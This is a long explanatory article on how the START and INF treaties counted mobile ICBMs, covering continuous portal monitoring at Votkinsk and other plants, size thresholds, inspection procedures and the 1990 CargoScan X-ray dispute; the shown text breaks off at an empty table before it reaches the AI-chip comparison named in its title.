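# How the START Treaty Tracked Mobile Missiles, and Whether AI Chips Could Be Tracked the Same Way

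## Why missiles on trucks were hard to count

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear forces. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It covered heavy bombers, submarine-launched missiles and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km. The 1979 SALT II treaty (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) defines that threshold as the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union.

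The *START Treaty*, as published by the U.S. State Department, gave each side seven years to reduce its deployed missiles and bombers, or "delivery vehicles", to 1,600 and the warheads on them to 6,000. It also set lower limits within the 6,000, including one of 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs. For each type of missile, the two governments agreed on a number of warheads and counted that number for every missile of the type, even if it carried fewer.

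Both sides had to make large cuts to meet the treaty's overall limits. Under its counting rules, the Soviet Union had 2,500 delivery vehicles and 10,271 warheads in September 1990, and the United States had 2,246 and 10,563, according to the American commentary in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. Neither side was over the limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles when the treaty was signed, so that limit restricted growth but forced no cuts.

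The Soviet Union collapsed five months after START was signed. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine replaced it as parties to the treaty under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992. Russia then withheld its ratification documents until the other three had settled what would happen to the missiles on their territory. START came into force in December 1994. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022), the reductions were complete in 2001. The treaty expired in December 2009, at the end of its fifteen-year term.

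### What satellites could count

The treaties before START limited launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine tubes, and mostly did not limit the missiles themselves. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972 with an Interim Agreement that froze launchers at existing levels, which the U.S. government chronology *Strategic Nuclear Weapons* gives as 1,710 for the United States and 2,347 for the Soviet Union. There were no on-site inspections. Each side checked the other with what Article V, reprinted in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, calls "national technical means of verification", meaning a state's own remote monitoring tools, chiefly satellites. The term allowed the agreement to avoid mentioning satellite photography, which was a sensitive subject.

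Silos suit this method because building one means digging a deep hole and pouring concrete over many months, in one place and in the open. START began counting a new silo once the concrete was in, or twelve months after digging started, whichever came first. Submarines move, but a navy has only a few dozen, builds them in a handful of yards and brings them back to known ports. START began counting a submarine's missile tubes when the yard first put the boat in the water.

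Missile launchers on trucks are hard to count from photographs. Workers assemble them under a roof, so there is no construction site to photograph, and START could begin counting a mobile launcher only when it first left its factory. After that, the launcher can move between bases. If an analyst finds nine launchers at one base on Monday and nine at another on Thursday, there may be eighteen, or the same nine may have moved, and any number more may be in garages. To check a limit, a government needs to know the maximum number of launchers, but such photographs give only a minimum, which is the most launchers seen at one time.

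Even a perfect count of the trucks would not give the number of missiles. A Soviet-type mobile ICBM leaves its factory sealed in a launch canister, the tube in which crews store, move and fire it, and nothing ties a canister to one particular truck. SALT I had avoided this problem because its ban on starting new ICBM launchers applied only to "fixed, land-based" ones, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*.

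In 1989, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told President Bush that mobile ICBMs posed the greatest verification problems in START, because monitoring them was inherently difficult and there was a lot of room for cheating. His memorandum is attached to national security adviser Brent Scowcroft's *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. The Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, agreed in *Verifying START* that mobile missiles would be harder to count than silos, but argued that satellites, inspections and cooperative measures together would make up for this.

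### Two Soviet missiles, and why they hid

By the last years of the talks, the Soviet Union had two mobile ICBMs in service. The SS-25 (Soviet name RS-12M) carried one warhead and traveled on a heavy road vehicle that also raised and fired it. The SS-24 (RS-22) carried ten warheads and rode on railcars, though the Soviets also put some in silos. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Changes Missile Stand in Negotiations* reported in September 1989 that the United States had no mobile ICBM in service. The United States was considering two, a rail version of its ten-warhead Peacekeeper (MX) and a small road-mobile missile.

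A state puts a missile on wheels so that it will survive an attack. The other side knows where every silo is and can aim at it in advance, but it can't aim at a launcher that may be anywhere in a few thousand square kilometers of forest. The owner therefore keeps the ability to retaliate and has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from April 1989, adds a geographical reason in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. He writes that the United States had air bases near Soviet territory and free access to two oceans, while Soviet submarines had to leave port through waters where the Americans could follow them. The Soviet Union did have more land than any other country, which gave it room to move missiles around.

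American planners reasoned the same way about putting their own Peacekeeper missiles on trains. The National Security Council (NSC) paper in Scowcroft's bundle describes trains that would blend into commercial rail traffic, so an attacker would have to bombard the whole network or search it. Some officials thought this made mobile missiles stabilizing. But Washington's motives were mixed, and the same paper lists fewer Soviet "relocatable targets" as a gain for the United States.

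Mobile missiles were meant to be hard to find, so a government that hid its launchers was not necessarily cheating. A verifier could fairly ask how many missiles there were, but not where they were at any given hour. In practice, hiding the missiles also made them harder to count. U.S. intelligence agencies believed that monitoring would improve if no more than about 10 percent of road-mobile missiles were away from their small home areas at one time. But one American plan, for basing the small missile in the Southwest, might have needed up to 30 percent away, and some officials thought no fixed percentage would keep the missiles safe.

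In Article IX of START, each side promised not to use concealment that impedes the other's satellites. The same paragraph exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas", where mobile missiles were kept. This exemption was acceptable only because other parts of the treaty gave each side a way to count the missiles.

### Spare missiles and breakout

The limits of 1,600 and 6,000 applied to deployed missiles, those that counted as sitting on a launcher. A missile in storage, transit, repair or testing was non-deployed. This distinction was deliberately crude. Every deployed launcher counted as holding one missile, even if it was plainly empty, and a missile that a crew had removed for maintenance still counted as aboard as long as it stayed at the base. According to the FAS analysis, these rules prevented governments from lowering their totals by pointing to empty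 launchers and ensured that no missile was counted twice.

Missile forces normally keep spares to fire in tests and to replace missiles that need repair. The United States also wanted to use old missiles as space launchers. In 1989, civilian officials at the Pentagon opposed any rule requiring a missile to be destroyed with each launcher, and START set no overall limit on spare missiles for silos.

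Spare mobile missiles made breakout easier than spare silo missiles did. In arms control, breakout means a rapid rise above treaty limits using weapons that a state has already built or stored. Using an extra silo missile requires digging another silo or reloading one that has already fired, while an extra mobile missile needs only another truck. Fifty hidden missiles with ten warheads each would add 500 warheads, nearly half of the mobile allowance. START therefore capped spares for mobile launchers at 250 and banned rapid-reload systems. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, Richard Burt told Secretary of State James Baker that the 250 would include both silo and rail SS-24s. The Soviets had wanted to exclude the silo version, and the Americans presumably worried that a spare officially meant for a silo could end up on a train.

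The same worry was also an argument against an American idea for hiding missiles, the "movable" ICBM, which crews would have shuffled among many cheap vertical shelters. Several administrations had studied such schemes and rejected them for reasons other than arms control. The NSC staff added in 1989 that the shelter version would be far harder to verify than mobile missiles, because the owner could quickly harden the shelters into real silos and fill them with stored missiles.

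How many hidden missiles should worry a government is a matter of judgment. The American standard, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, is whether the United States can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. *Verifying START* argued that with thousands of warheads left on each side, only large-scale cheating would be significant, and it would be easy to detect. That argument is strong for single-warhead missiles, since each hidden truck adds only one warhead, and weaker for the multiple-warhead SS-24. The NSC staff drew the same distinction when they wrote that single-warhead mobile missiles did not pose the same breakout threat.

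### From a ban to a ceiling

The United States first proposed to ban mobile missiles, in November 1985, citing the difficulty of verification. In the fall of 1986 it offered to allow some if there was a way to verify them, within a shared limit of 1,650 warheads that also covered heavy missiles. The draft treaty of May 1987 restored the ban. In *Memorandum From the Chief Negotiator on Strategic Offensive Arms (Lehman)*, Ronald Lehman advised President Reagan against lifting it, arguing that the Soviets had not earned the concession. He wanted permission to ask them how they would address American concerns about verification. By the Moscow summit of mid-1988, the two sides had agreed that mobile ICBMs, if the treaty allowed them, would stay in restricted areas except during occasional dispersals.

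Cheney took the same position in 1989 but added a second condition. He wanted to keep the ban until the negotiators had agreed on effective verification and Congress had committed money to American mobile missiles. He argued that Washington would lose its leverage over inspection rules if it dropped the ban before agreeing on verification, and that only the Soviet Union would have mobile missiles if Congress didn't fund American ones. Scowcroft also advised Bush to keep the ban for the time being.

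At a ministerial meeting in Wyoming that September, the Soviet side accepted the American proposals on the elements of verification for mobile ICBMs, and Baker withdrew the proposed U.S. ban on them, contingent on Congress paying for U.S. mobiles. The Los Angeles Times noted that the administration had until then called a treaty on such missiles impossible to verify. The missiles had not changed, but the Soviet government had become willing to let foreigners watch its factories and bases, as it was already doing for shorter-range missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty.

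Negotiators settled the limit on mobile warheads last. The Soviets had proposed 1,600, and American officials had discussed 800 to 1,000 among themselves. Bush and Gorbachev agreed on 1,100 in Washington at the start of June 1990. That spring, some in the administration had revived a narrower ban on mobile missiles with more than one warhead. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Minuet* (1990) pointed out that this would combine two bans that Washington had earlier refused separately. START did not adopt it, and the limit of 1,100 covered warheads on both trains and trucks.

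Nazarkin remembers a different sequence, in which the subject was "practically frozen" until 1989 because Washington was thinking of deploying mobile missiles itself, and Washington turned to tough controls on the Soviet ones after dropping that idea. The American documents confirm that Washington wanted its own mobile missiles, but they show that it lifted the ban while it still meant to build them. Bush halted the rail and road programs on 27 September 1991, eight weeks after he signed the treaty. From then on, the only mobile ICBMs for START to count were Soviet ones, and later those of the successor states.

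Under START, American monitors counted each mobile missile as it left its assembly plant. The missile carried a unique identifier, a production number that inspectors could read later. Its owner reported it in a shared database and gave notice of its movements. Once on a road-mobile launcher, it was based in a declared restricted area of at most five square kilometers, within a deployment area of at most 125,000 square kilometers where the launcher could drive. On request, crews had to display the launchers at chosen sites in the open so that satellites could photograph them. Inspectors could visit the base, and could also visit other plants to look for covert assembly. Unless a crew fired it first, the missile stayed in the count until its owner destroyed it by the agreed procedure.

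## How the factory gate was watched

Article XI of START, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Articles*, gave each side the right to monitor the other's mobile-ICBM plants continuously "to confirm the number" of missiles produced. The rules for this monitoring are in the State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* (the Inspection Protocol) and its annexes. Under the protocol, monitors stayed at a plant, while inspectors came for short visits.

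The monitors counted only complete mobile ICBMs or, if the owner stored and shipped its missiles in pieces, first stages, the large bottom sections that fire first. They did not count launchers, such as missile trucks. Soviet missiles left the factory complete, in launch canisters. The American Peacekeeper traveled in stages, so monitors at the American plant looked for first stages.

The right to monitor began thirty days after the treaty came into force. According to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), START monitoring began at Votkinsk in Russia and Pavlograd in Ukraine in January 1995. Both governments had already monitored one of the other's plants under the INF Treaty, and the equipment each listed for START resembled what it had installed there, according to the American commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

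### The fence and its openings

The host, meaning the side that owned the plant, drew the plant's boundary and built a fence along it. It also had to limit the ways out to:

- one portal, with no more than one rail line through it
- no more than two other road exits, and no other rail exit
- no more than four doors for staff, none wider than one meter

Anything large enough to be or hold a missile had to leave through the portal. A mobile missile in its canister is almost two meters across and would not fit through a staff door, so the monitors could ignore workers going home.

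A strip of ground ran along the fence, and the two sides had to agree on its boundaries. Monitors could enter the strip at any hour if they told their escort first. The host had to keep an escort on duty day and night and provide a car on request. The monitors could go all the way around the plant but had no right to go inside.

The protocol also covered less obvious routes. No open tunnel could run under the strip, and no canal, waterway or open culvert could cross it. Monitors could examine any tunnel or culvert that the host had blocked. The host had to tell the monitors before an aircraft landed inside the fence, except in an emergency. It also had to tell them before anyone put up a crane within 20 meters of the strip, presumably because a crane could lift a canister over the fence.

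Up to thirty monitors could work at a plant, with fifteen more during setup of the system and five more for maintenance visits. Staffing the post around the clock took four or five shifts, so perhaps six or seven of the thirty were on duty at any hour. The host could reject any monitor it found unacceptable, but it could refuse an inspector only because of a criminal charge, a conviction or an earlier expulsion. The host probably had more say over monitors because they lived beside a missile factory for weeks at a time.

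### What the sensors did

Annex 9 to the protocol, published as the U.S. State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal*, lists each side's equipment separately. The two systems did the same jobs in somewhat different ways.

| Place | American equipment at a Soviet plant | Soviet equipment at the American plant | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal | Induction loops, infrared beams, gate sensors, video cameras, scales | Infrared and magnetic sensors, measuring cameras, scales | Warn of a vehicle, hold it at a barrier, film it and measure it |
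| Road exits | The same without scales, plus seals for unused gates | The same without scales, plus infrared arrays and a Doppler speed sensor | Find vehicles large enough for a missile, which the host then sends to the portal |
| Fence | Cameras and lights, 50 meters or less apart, with video motion detectors | Sensor cable in two parallel lines along the mesh | Show a possible breach and where it is |
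| Operations center | Screens, recorders, traffic controls, backup generator | Much the same | Bring all the signals together in one building with a clear view of the portal |

These sensors detected movement and measured size, and the scales weighed road vehicles, but none of them could identify a missile. Annex 9 lists no radiation detectors. A vehicle approaching the portal set off a sensor in the road or broke an infrared beam, which alerted the monitors in the operations center. The monitors controlled the traffic lights and barriers, so they could hold the vehicle while cameras recorded it against a fixed measuring rod.

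The Soviet equipment for the road exits measured vehicles as they moved. A Doppler sensor beside the road measured the speed of each oncoming vehicle, and a column of infrared transmitters sent beams across the road to a column of receivers. Multiplying the speed by the time the beams stayed broken gave the vehicle's length, so a truck that moved at two meters per second and blocked the beams for six seconds was 12 meters long. The number of blocked beams gave a vehicle's height. At the portal, a backup magnetic sensor distinguished vehicles from other things that might cross a beam.

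The two sides' equipment differed most at the fences. American monitors watched theirs on video, with motion detectors to alert them to a camera. The Soviet side planned to fasten cable to the mesh in segments of up to 500 meters, and the commentary explains that changes in the fence's tension would warn of a breach. The American list, unlike the Soviet one, also includes devices to authenticate the signals from cameras and sensors, which would help to detect a host that fed false pictures into the line. Each side had to weigh the other's trucks on scales that the other supplied.

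### How large an object had to be

The monitors examined only objects large enough to hold a missile, so the size threshold determined how much of the plant's traffic they checked. For missiles shipped in canisters, the protocol set the threshold at 90 percent of both the length and the diameter of the shortest canister in which the owner shipped the assembled missile without its front section, the part that carries the warheads.

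The U.S. State Department's *Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* lists the resulting figures for the Soviet side as 17.46 meters in length and 1.76 meters in diameter. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's standing body for settling such details, replaced the original figures, based on the SS-25, with these, based on the later RS-12M Variant 2. Dividing the new figures by 0.9 gives a canister about 19.4 meters long and 1.96 meters across.

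Under a second allowance, an object counted as large enough if each of its dimensions reached 97 percent of the specified figure. If that rule applied to the figures above, as the order of the paragraphs suggests, the effective threshold was about 16.9 meters by 1.71 meters. A 20-meter pipe one meter wide was too thin to qualify for a search, and a standard forty-foot shipping container, 12.2 meters long, was too short. Most ordinary trucks could therefore leave a Soviet plant without a search.

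The American threshold was 8.4 by 2.3 meters, based on the first stage of the Peacekeeper. A long box trailer can reach those dimensions, so more of an American plant's ordinary traffic could face closer inspection. Soviet plants had less of their ordinary traffic exposed this way because they shipped missiles whole.

It also left a gap, because a first stage on its own was much shorter than the Soviet threshold. Inspectors searching other sites for SS-25 stages used a length of only 7.4 meters. A plant could in principle send out stages without being stopped, for assembly elsewhere. The treaty dealt with this partly at the gate. At plants that made mobile missiles with more than one warhead, monitors could check containers and vehicles up to five times a year for first-stage motors with their nozzles attached, using a threshold of 8.2 by 2.3 meters for the SS-24. According to the commentary,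 the five checks were a total for all such plants. There was no such check for single-warhead missiles, which fits the American view that these posed less of a breakout threat.

### The decision at the gate

The steps are in Annex 5, published as the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*. They amount to a decision tree:

1. **A vehicle reaches a road exit.** Monitors may measure it. If it is too small to hold a missile, it leaves. If it is large enough, it has to go to the portal.
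2. **A vehicle or object approaches the portal.** If it is too small, it passes without further inspection. If it is large enough, the escort must have declared it at least 30 minutes before it arrives and stated whether it is or contains a missile. For a missile, the escort also gives the number and type in writing.
3. **The escort has declared a missile.** Monitors look into the vehicle to see that the declared load is there. If the missile is in a launch canister, they view and measure the canister from outside. If it is in some other container, they may look inside, and the escort must take the missile out if they still can't confirm what it is. If it has no packaging, they view and measure the missile itself.
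4. **The escort has declared that there is no missile.** The escort must show this to the monitors' satisfaction and chooses how to do so. If the first test does not settle the question, a stricter one follows.

The tests in step 4 depend on the object. For a vehicle, monitors can measure the space inside or its doors, weigh the vehicle with its load, or look inside. For a container, they can measure it, look in after the escort has opened it, or view the contents after the escort has unloaded them. For an object under a cover, they can measure it with the cover on or ask the escort to pull the cover back, completely if necessary. If they find a container inside a vehicle, they test it separately.

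Annex 5 also gave the option of imaging the contents of containers and canisters with equipment that did not damage them. A host that preferred this had to give six months' notice if the equipment was not yet in place. According to the commentary, neither side had listed any imaging equipment in Annex 9, so the option depended on a further agreement.

#### A canister declared full

Suppose the plant is shipping one missile by rail. At 9:00 the escort gives the monitors a paper listing the missile's type, the number being shipped (one) and the expected arrival time (9:30). At the portal, a barrier holds the railcar while the monitors look inside and see a launch canister. They examine the canister from the outside and measure it at the points the escort shows them.

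A measurement within 3 percent of the figure in the treaty data is acceptable. For a canister 19.4 meters long, that is a margin of almost 60 centimeters either way. A monitor and an escort sign the measurements, a monitor reads the production number on the canister, and the railcar leaves. Annex 5 rules out any further inspection of the canister, so the monitors add one missile to their count without seeing it.

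#### A closed railcar declared empty

Later that morning the escort declares that a second railcar, closed and the same length as the first, has no missile inside. The screening equipment shows that the car is large enough to hold one, so the escort has to demonstrate that it isn't carrying one.

The escort might first have the monitors measure the railcar's doors. If a missile could not fit through them, the railcar may leave, regardless of its length. If the doors are large enough, Annex 5 allows weighing next, but the scales in Annex 9 were for road vehicles only. Without a separate agreement on rail scales, the remaining option is to look inside. The escort opens the railcar and leads the monitors to where they can see the whole interior. If it is empty, the railcar may leave.

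If there is a long crate inside, the monitors must also confirm that it does not hold a missile. They inspect a launch canister more closely if the escort has declared it empty than if it is full. The escort must either take off at least one end cap so that the monitors can look down the tube, or remove whatever is in it.

Some railcars needed to leave through the portal just to turn around. The commission later agreed on a procedure for this, now in Annex 5. The host gave 30 minutes' notice, two monitors stayed with the railcar until it came back, and nobody could unload it while it was outside. If all this happened without delay, the railcar was not inspected.

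### What the host could keep to itself

The host had reason to keep foreign monitors from learning plant secrets unrelated to the number of missiles made there. Its main protection was the escort's right to choose how a vehicle was checked. If a truck was long enough to hold a missile but carried something light, the escort could have it weighed, and it would leave unopened. The escort also chose the place from which monitors looked into a vehicle and the points at which they measured an object.

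Letting the host choose did little to weaken the monitoring. Measuring and weighing could only clear an object, by showing that it was too small or too light to hold a missile. If an object was not cleared, the monitors went on to the next test, and the last test was to look at the contents. A railcar with a complete missile inside would fail every test, whatever order the escort chose. The choice mainly affected how much the monitors learned about harmless cargo.

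One clause of the protocol weakened this. The host chose the test, and if the monitors could not carry it out because they had not brought the agreed equipment, or because it had broken through no fault of the host's, the host could refuse to choose another. Monitors with only one working instrument could lose their chance to check an object, so they had good reason to keep spares, which Annex 9 allowed them to store at the plant.

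Other rules limited what the monitors could record and send home:

- They could speak to the plant's staff only through the escort.
- The two sides agreed on the fixed field of view of each video camera.
- When a question arose about an object, the host took two photographs of it, and each side kept one.
- Monitoring data, including video snapshots, went out unencrypted over two dedicated telephone lines to the monitors' embassy or by satellite.

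The host could not interfere with the installed equipment or keep the monitors away from it. The visiting side paid for the system's electricity and upkeep.

If the monitors still had doubts after the last test, they could ask the escort to explain and have the object photographed. Any remaining doubts went into the monthly report, which the leader of the monitoring team had to deliver within three days of the end of each month. An escort also signed the report and could add written comments. It included the number of vehicles that had left through the portal with declared missiles, so the two governments had a signed figure to compare with the owner's data.

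### Why the empty railcar got the harder check

Monitors accepted a sealed canister as a missile but insisted on looking into railcars declared empty. They did so because START set a ceiling, and a state that wants to exceed a ceiling has to make its count look smaller than it is. If a plant shipped an empty canister and declared it full, the owner would have room for one fewer real missile, either as a spare under the limit of 250 or on its launchers. If the plant shipped a missile in a railcar declared empty, the owner would have a missile that did not count toward any limit.

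The host had reason to lie only when it was hiding a missile, so the monitors put most of their effort into checking declarations that there was no missile. They could check every object above the threshold, at any time of day, so a smuggler could not wait for a quota of inspections to run out. At bases and storage sites, each side had only fifteen routine inspections a year to confirm updated data. The advance declaration also helped, because if monitors then found a missile, the host could hardly claim that it had forgotten to report it.

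The light check on full canisters also suited the Soviet side, which did not want to take its missiles out. *START I*, an American legal analysis, reports the Soviet reasons in connection with destroying missiles. Soviet negotiators said the solid fuel was unstable and explosive outside the canister's controlled environment, cited technical and manufacturing considerations, and held as a matter of principle that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile. The analysis does not mention the factory gate, but the same arguments would apply at least as strongly to a new missile there.

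The monitors therefore confirmed that a full canister was the right kind for the declared missile, but they could not confirm that it had a missile in it, and they had no direct evidence of the missile's type. The canister was good evidence of the type only if no other missile would work in it, and the protocol partly addressed that. When a side declared a new mobile missile that would fit into an existing canister, either government could require an exhibition. The owner then had to show how the two canisters differed and that neither could launch the other's missile.

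If the monitors had counted an empty canister as full, its owner would also have had trouble removing it from the count later. When a state destroyed a mobile missile to remove it from the count, inspectors measured the canister and watched the destruction of the missile's stages. If they could not tell what type of missile was inside, they could look through a hatch or a newly cut opening, or the owner could take the missile out.

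The monitors also could not check the number of warheads. A missile could leave the plant without its front section, and the treaty left warhead counts to inspections of deployed missiles. A count at the gate could not include missiles from an undeclared factory.

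## The record of monitoring at Votkinsk

American monitors first came to Votkinsk in July 1988 to enforce the INF Treaty, more than six years before START monitoring began there. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The ban covered the SS-20, a mobile missile that the Votkinsk plant had assembled, but not the SS-25, the ICBM that the plant continued to assemble.

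START monitors had most reason to doubt loads that the escort declared empty, whereas INF monitors had most reason to doubt those declared to be missiles, because an SS-20 could leave the plant in an SS-25's canister.

### Telling the two missiles apart

The Pentagon created the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) in January 1988 to carry out the INF inspections. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the agency's official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar first stages, had canisters close in size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25, a 20-centimeter difference that nobody could measure from outside a sealed canister.

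The United States had pressed harder than the Soviet Union for permanent monitors at the gates, according to National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. But Soviet negotiators proposed that the monitors at Votkinsk use imaging devices to measure the length and diameter of a missile inside its canister. The treaty also let the monitors choose eight canisters a year for the Soviets to open so the monitors could see the missile inside.

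Opening eight canisters a year could deter cheating but could not rule it out. If the plant shipped 40 missiles in a year, five of them SS-20s, and the monitors picked eight canisters at random, they would miss all five about 31 percent of the time. If only one were an SS-20, they would miss it 80 percent of the time. Scanning every canister would close that gap, so the U.S. government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until it had a working scanner.

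### The first twenty months

Colonel Douglas Englund led 19 inspectors to Votkinsk, where an advance party of five was waiting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes their first weeks. They lived in a hotel in Votkinsk, a city closed to foreigners, and Soviet escorts drove them 15 km to the plant for each shift. Their compound there covered about one hectare, 50 yards from the plant's main exit. They patrolled the 4.7 km perimeter and measured railcars by hand, always in pairs and with Soviet escorts and interpreters.

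In mid-August, employees of a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, took over most of the work. The 23 Hughes employees included civil engineers, electronic technicians, Russian linguists, physician assistants and chefs. A handful of OSIA officers stayed in charge and dealt with the Soviet side. By June 1989, the Americans were using traffic lights, gates, television cameras and infrared devices that measured the outline of passing vehicles, and Soviet engineers had built them three dormitories and an office building.

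The X-ray scanner, called CargoScan, was not ready in June 1989. It was designed so that a cable would pull each missile railcar through a building, and the monitors would measure the missile's second stage from the X-ray image. Soviet engineers still had to finish the building, and the Americans still had to deliver and test the equipment. Soviet officials then had to approve the machine and the operating procedures before scanning could begin, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Until March 1990, the monitors had only outside measurements and the eight openings a year to determine which missile was in a canister.

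### The dispute over the X-ray machine

In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that set detailed rules for the equipment at both INF plants, including CargoScan. The Americans installed CargoScan's X-ray source in January 1990 and soon declared the system ready. The Soviets disagreed and in late February raised concerns about X-ray safety, the storage of magnetic tapes and joint operating procedures.

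Justin Lifflander, one of the American monitors, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also feared that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) also reported that the Soviets did not want the machine to photograph more of a missile than was needed to determine its dimensions.

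On 1 March, Soviet officials declared that a railcar carrying a missile was leaving the plant. The Americans measured it, confirmed that it held a missile and asked for a scan. The Soviets refused because they had not accepted that the scanner was ready. Both sides then agreed to move the railcar into a climate-controlled building in the American compound, where the monitors watched it constantly while officials in Washington and Moscow discussed what to do.

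On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said they were taking the railcar away and that more missiles would leave without scans. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, declared that the Soviets had denied a treaty right. He had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Lifflander recalls that the monitors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, consistent with an SS-25. Two more missile railcars left that day after manual inspections.

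Secretary of State Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments sent experts, who spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept CargoScan within the terms of the December memorandum. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning railcars.

The Americans recorded the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation (Willford 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*; Lifflander). The evidence supports that choice. The Soviets opened the first canister, which did not hold an SS-20. They then accepted the scanner within weeks, which they would have had less reason to do if they had been shipping banned missiles. But the monitors did not see inside the other two canisters, and nobody could determine afterward what those had held.

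The two governments had agreed to imaging in 1987, but they had not settled who would decide when the machine was ready. Because the host had to approve the equipment, it could delay the scans without openly rejecting them. The monitors could still measure, take photographs and ask to see inside a canister, which limited the damage.

The dispute reached cabinet level partly because of politics outside the plant. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the INF Treaty were citing the scanner's delays as proof that nobody could verify the treaty. A few days earlier, the public had learned that East Germany held 24 SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty also banned. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Bush administration feared critics would use the two cases against START. According to Lifflander, the plant's managers were also in a hurry because the Soviet Defense Ministry was fining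 them for late deliveries, and they told the Americans, half joking, that the fines had reached $27,000.

### The Soviet post in Utah

The Soviet monitors worked at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made motors for the Pershing II, an American missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States was not building any missile that could be mistaken for a banned one, so it offered this plant to give the Soviets a site to monitor in return.

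Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived with 21 inspectors on 2 July 1988 and postponed the start of monitoring until 5 July out of respect for the Fourth of July holiday. His team watched every vehicle that left the 185-acre site. The Federation of American Scientists puts the traffic at 400 to 500 vehicles a week, or roughly 21,000 to 26,000 a year if that rate held.

The size threshold at Magna was low because a Pershing II first stage was only 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across. The December 1989 memorandum lowered the length threshold to 3.25 meters. Many ordinary delivery trucks could carry an object of that size, so monitoring affected much more of the plant's daily business than it would have under the later START thresholds. The Soviets measured suspicious cargo with a tape and a fixed rod. They had the right to install an imaging system at Magna but chose not to, and the Americans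 did not use the rail and road scales they could have used at Votkinsk.

The official history describes reciprocity as a constant concern. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Magna to see it for themselves. The Soviet monitors in Utah spoke to service clubs, community groups and business organizations and took part in sports events. They moved into a new $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool. Their hosts did not allow private home visits.

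The Americans at Votkinsk had less freedom. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse there from February 1991, wrote that monitors worked 12-hour shifts several times a week and had to ask a day in advance to leave the compound. The Soviets often refused, and escorts accompanied the monitors on every trip. She also described close friendships and dinners with Soviet officials at a country house in the forest. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* adds that the work led to marriages.

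INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, the limit the two sides had set. Either side could have lost its monitoring rights earlier if the Soviet Union, or later Russia, had gone twelve months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one. The monitors stayed to the end, so the Votkinsk line probably never stopped for that long.

### START monitoring at three plants

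START gave the United States the right to monitor plants in Russia and Ukraine, and the other side the right to monitor one in Utah, but only Votkinsk had a long-term monitoring post.

The American detachment already at Votkinsk took on the START work on 12 January 1995 while continuing the INF work. To allow both at once, the two sides needed a separate agreement in the START commission, number 43 in the U.S. Department of Defense's list. They were still adjusting the rules years after the treaty came into force, through later agreements that changed the specifications of the portal equipment and dealt with the inspection of launch canisters.

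The Americans had no existing post to take over at Pavlograd, in Ukraine. Willford reports that OSIA's director, Brigadier General Gregory Govan, led a team of 26 there on the same January day. The Air Force flew in more than 140,000 pounds (about 64 metric tons) of equipment and supplies from Germany, and trucks carried it to the plant.

Ukraine had declared in November 1992 that the plant no longer made SS-24s, and it argued that a paragraph of the treaty required the monitors to leave by 31 May 1995. The United States read the same paragraph as extending monitoring in some cases, not as setting a cutoff. It also held that the treaty let it monitor a plant for a year after production ended, and it intended to use that right at the first opportunity. At a summit in Kyiv, President Clinton agreed to withdraw the monitors on Ukraine's date. In return, Ukraine accepted periodic inspections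 to check that production had not resumed.

The post operated for less than five months, at a plant that had declared an end to production more than two years earlier. If that declaration was true, the monitors counted no new missiles there. Monitoring started late because START took almost three and a half years to enter into force after it was signed. Monitoring the gate could not show what the plant had shipped in the meantime.

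The American plant was Thiokol's at Promontory, Utah, which assembled the Peacekeeper missile. DTRA describes it as the place where the Russian post "was to be located". Russia's right to set up a post there lapsed on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile. Russia apparently never set one up.

### What the monitors could be sure of

The record is strongest on the number of large objects that left through the gate, because monitors watched the exits day and night for 21 years and a missile canister was too big to miss. The monitors' knowledge of what was inside the canisters was less certain and changed over time.

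| Period | Work on a declared missile | What monitors confirmed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
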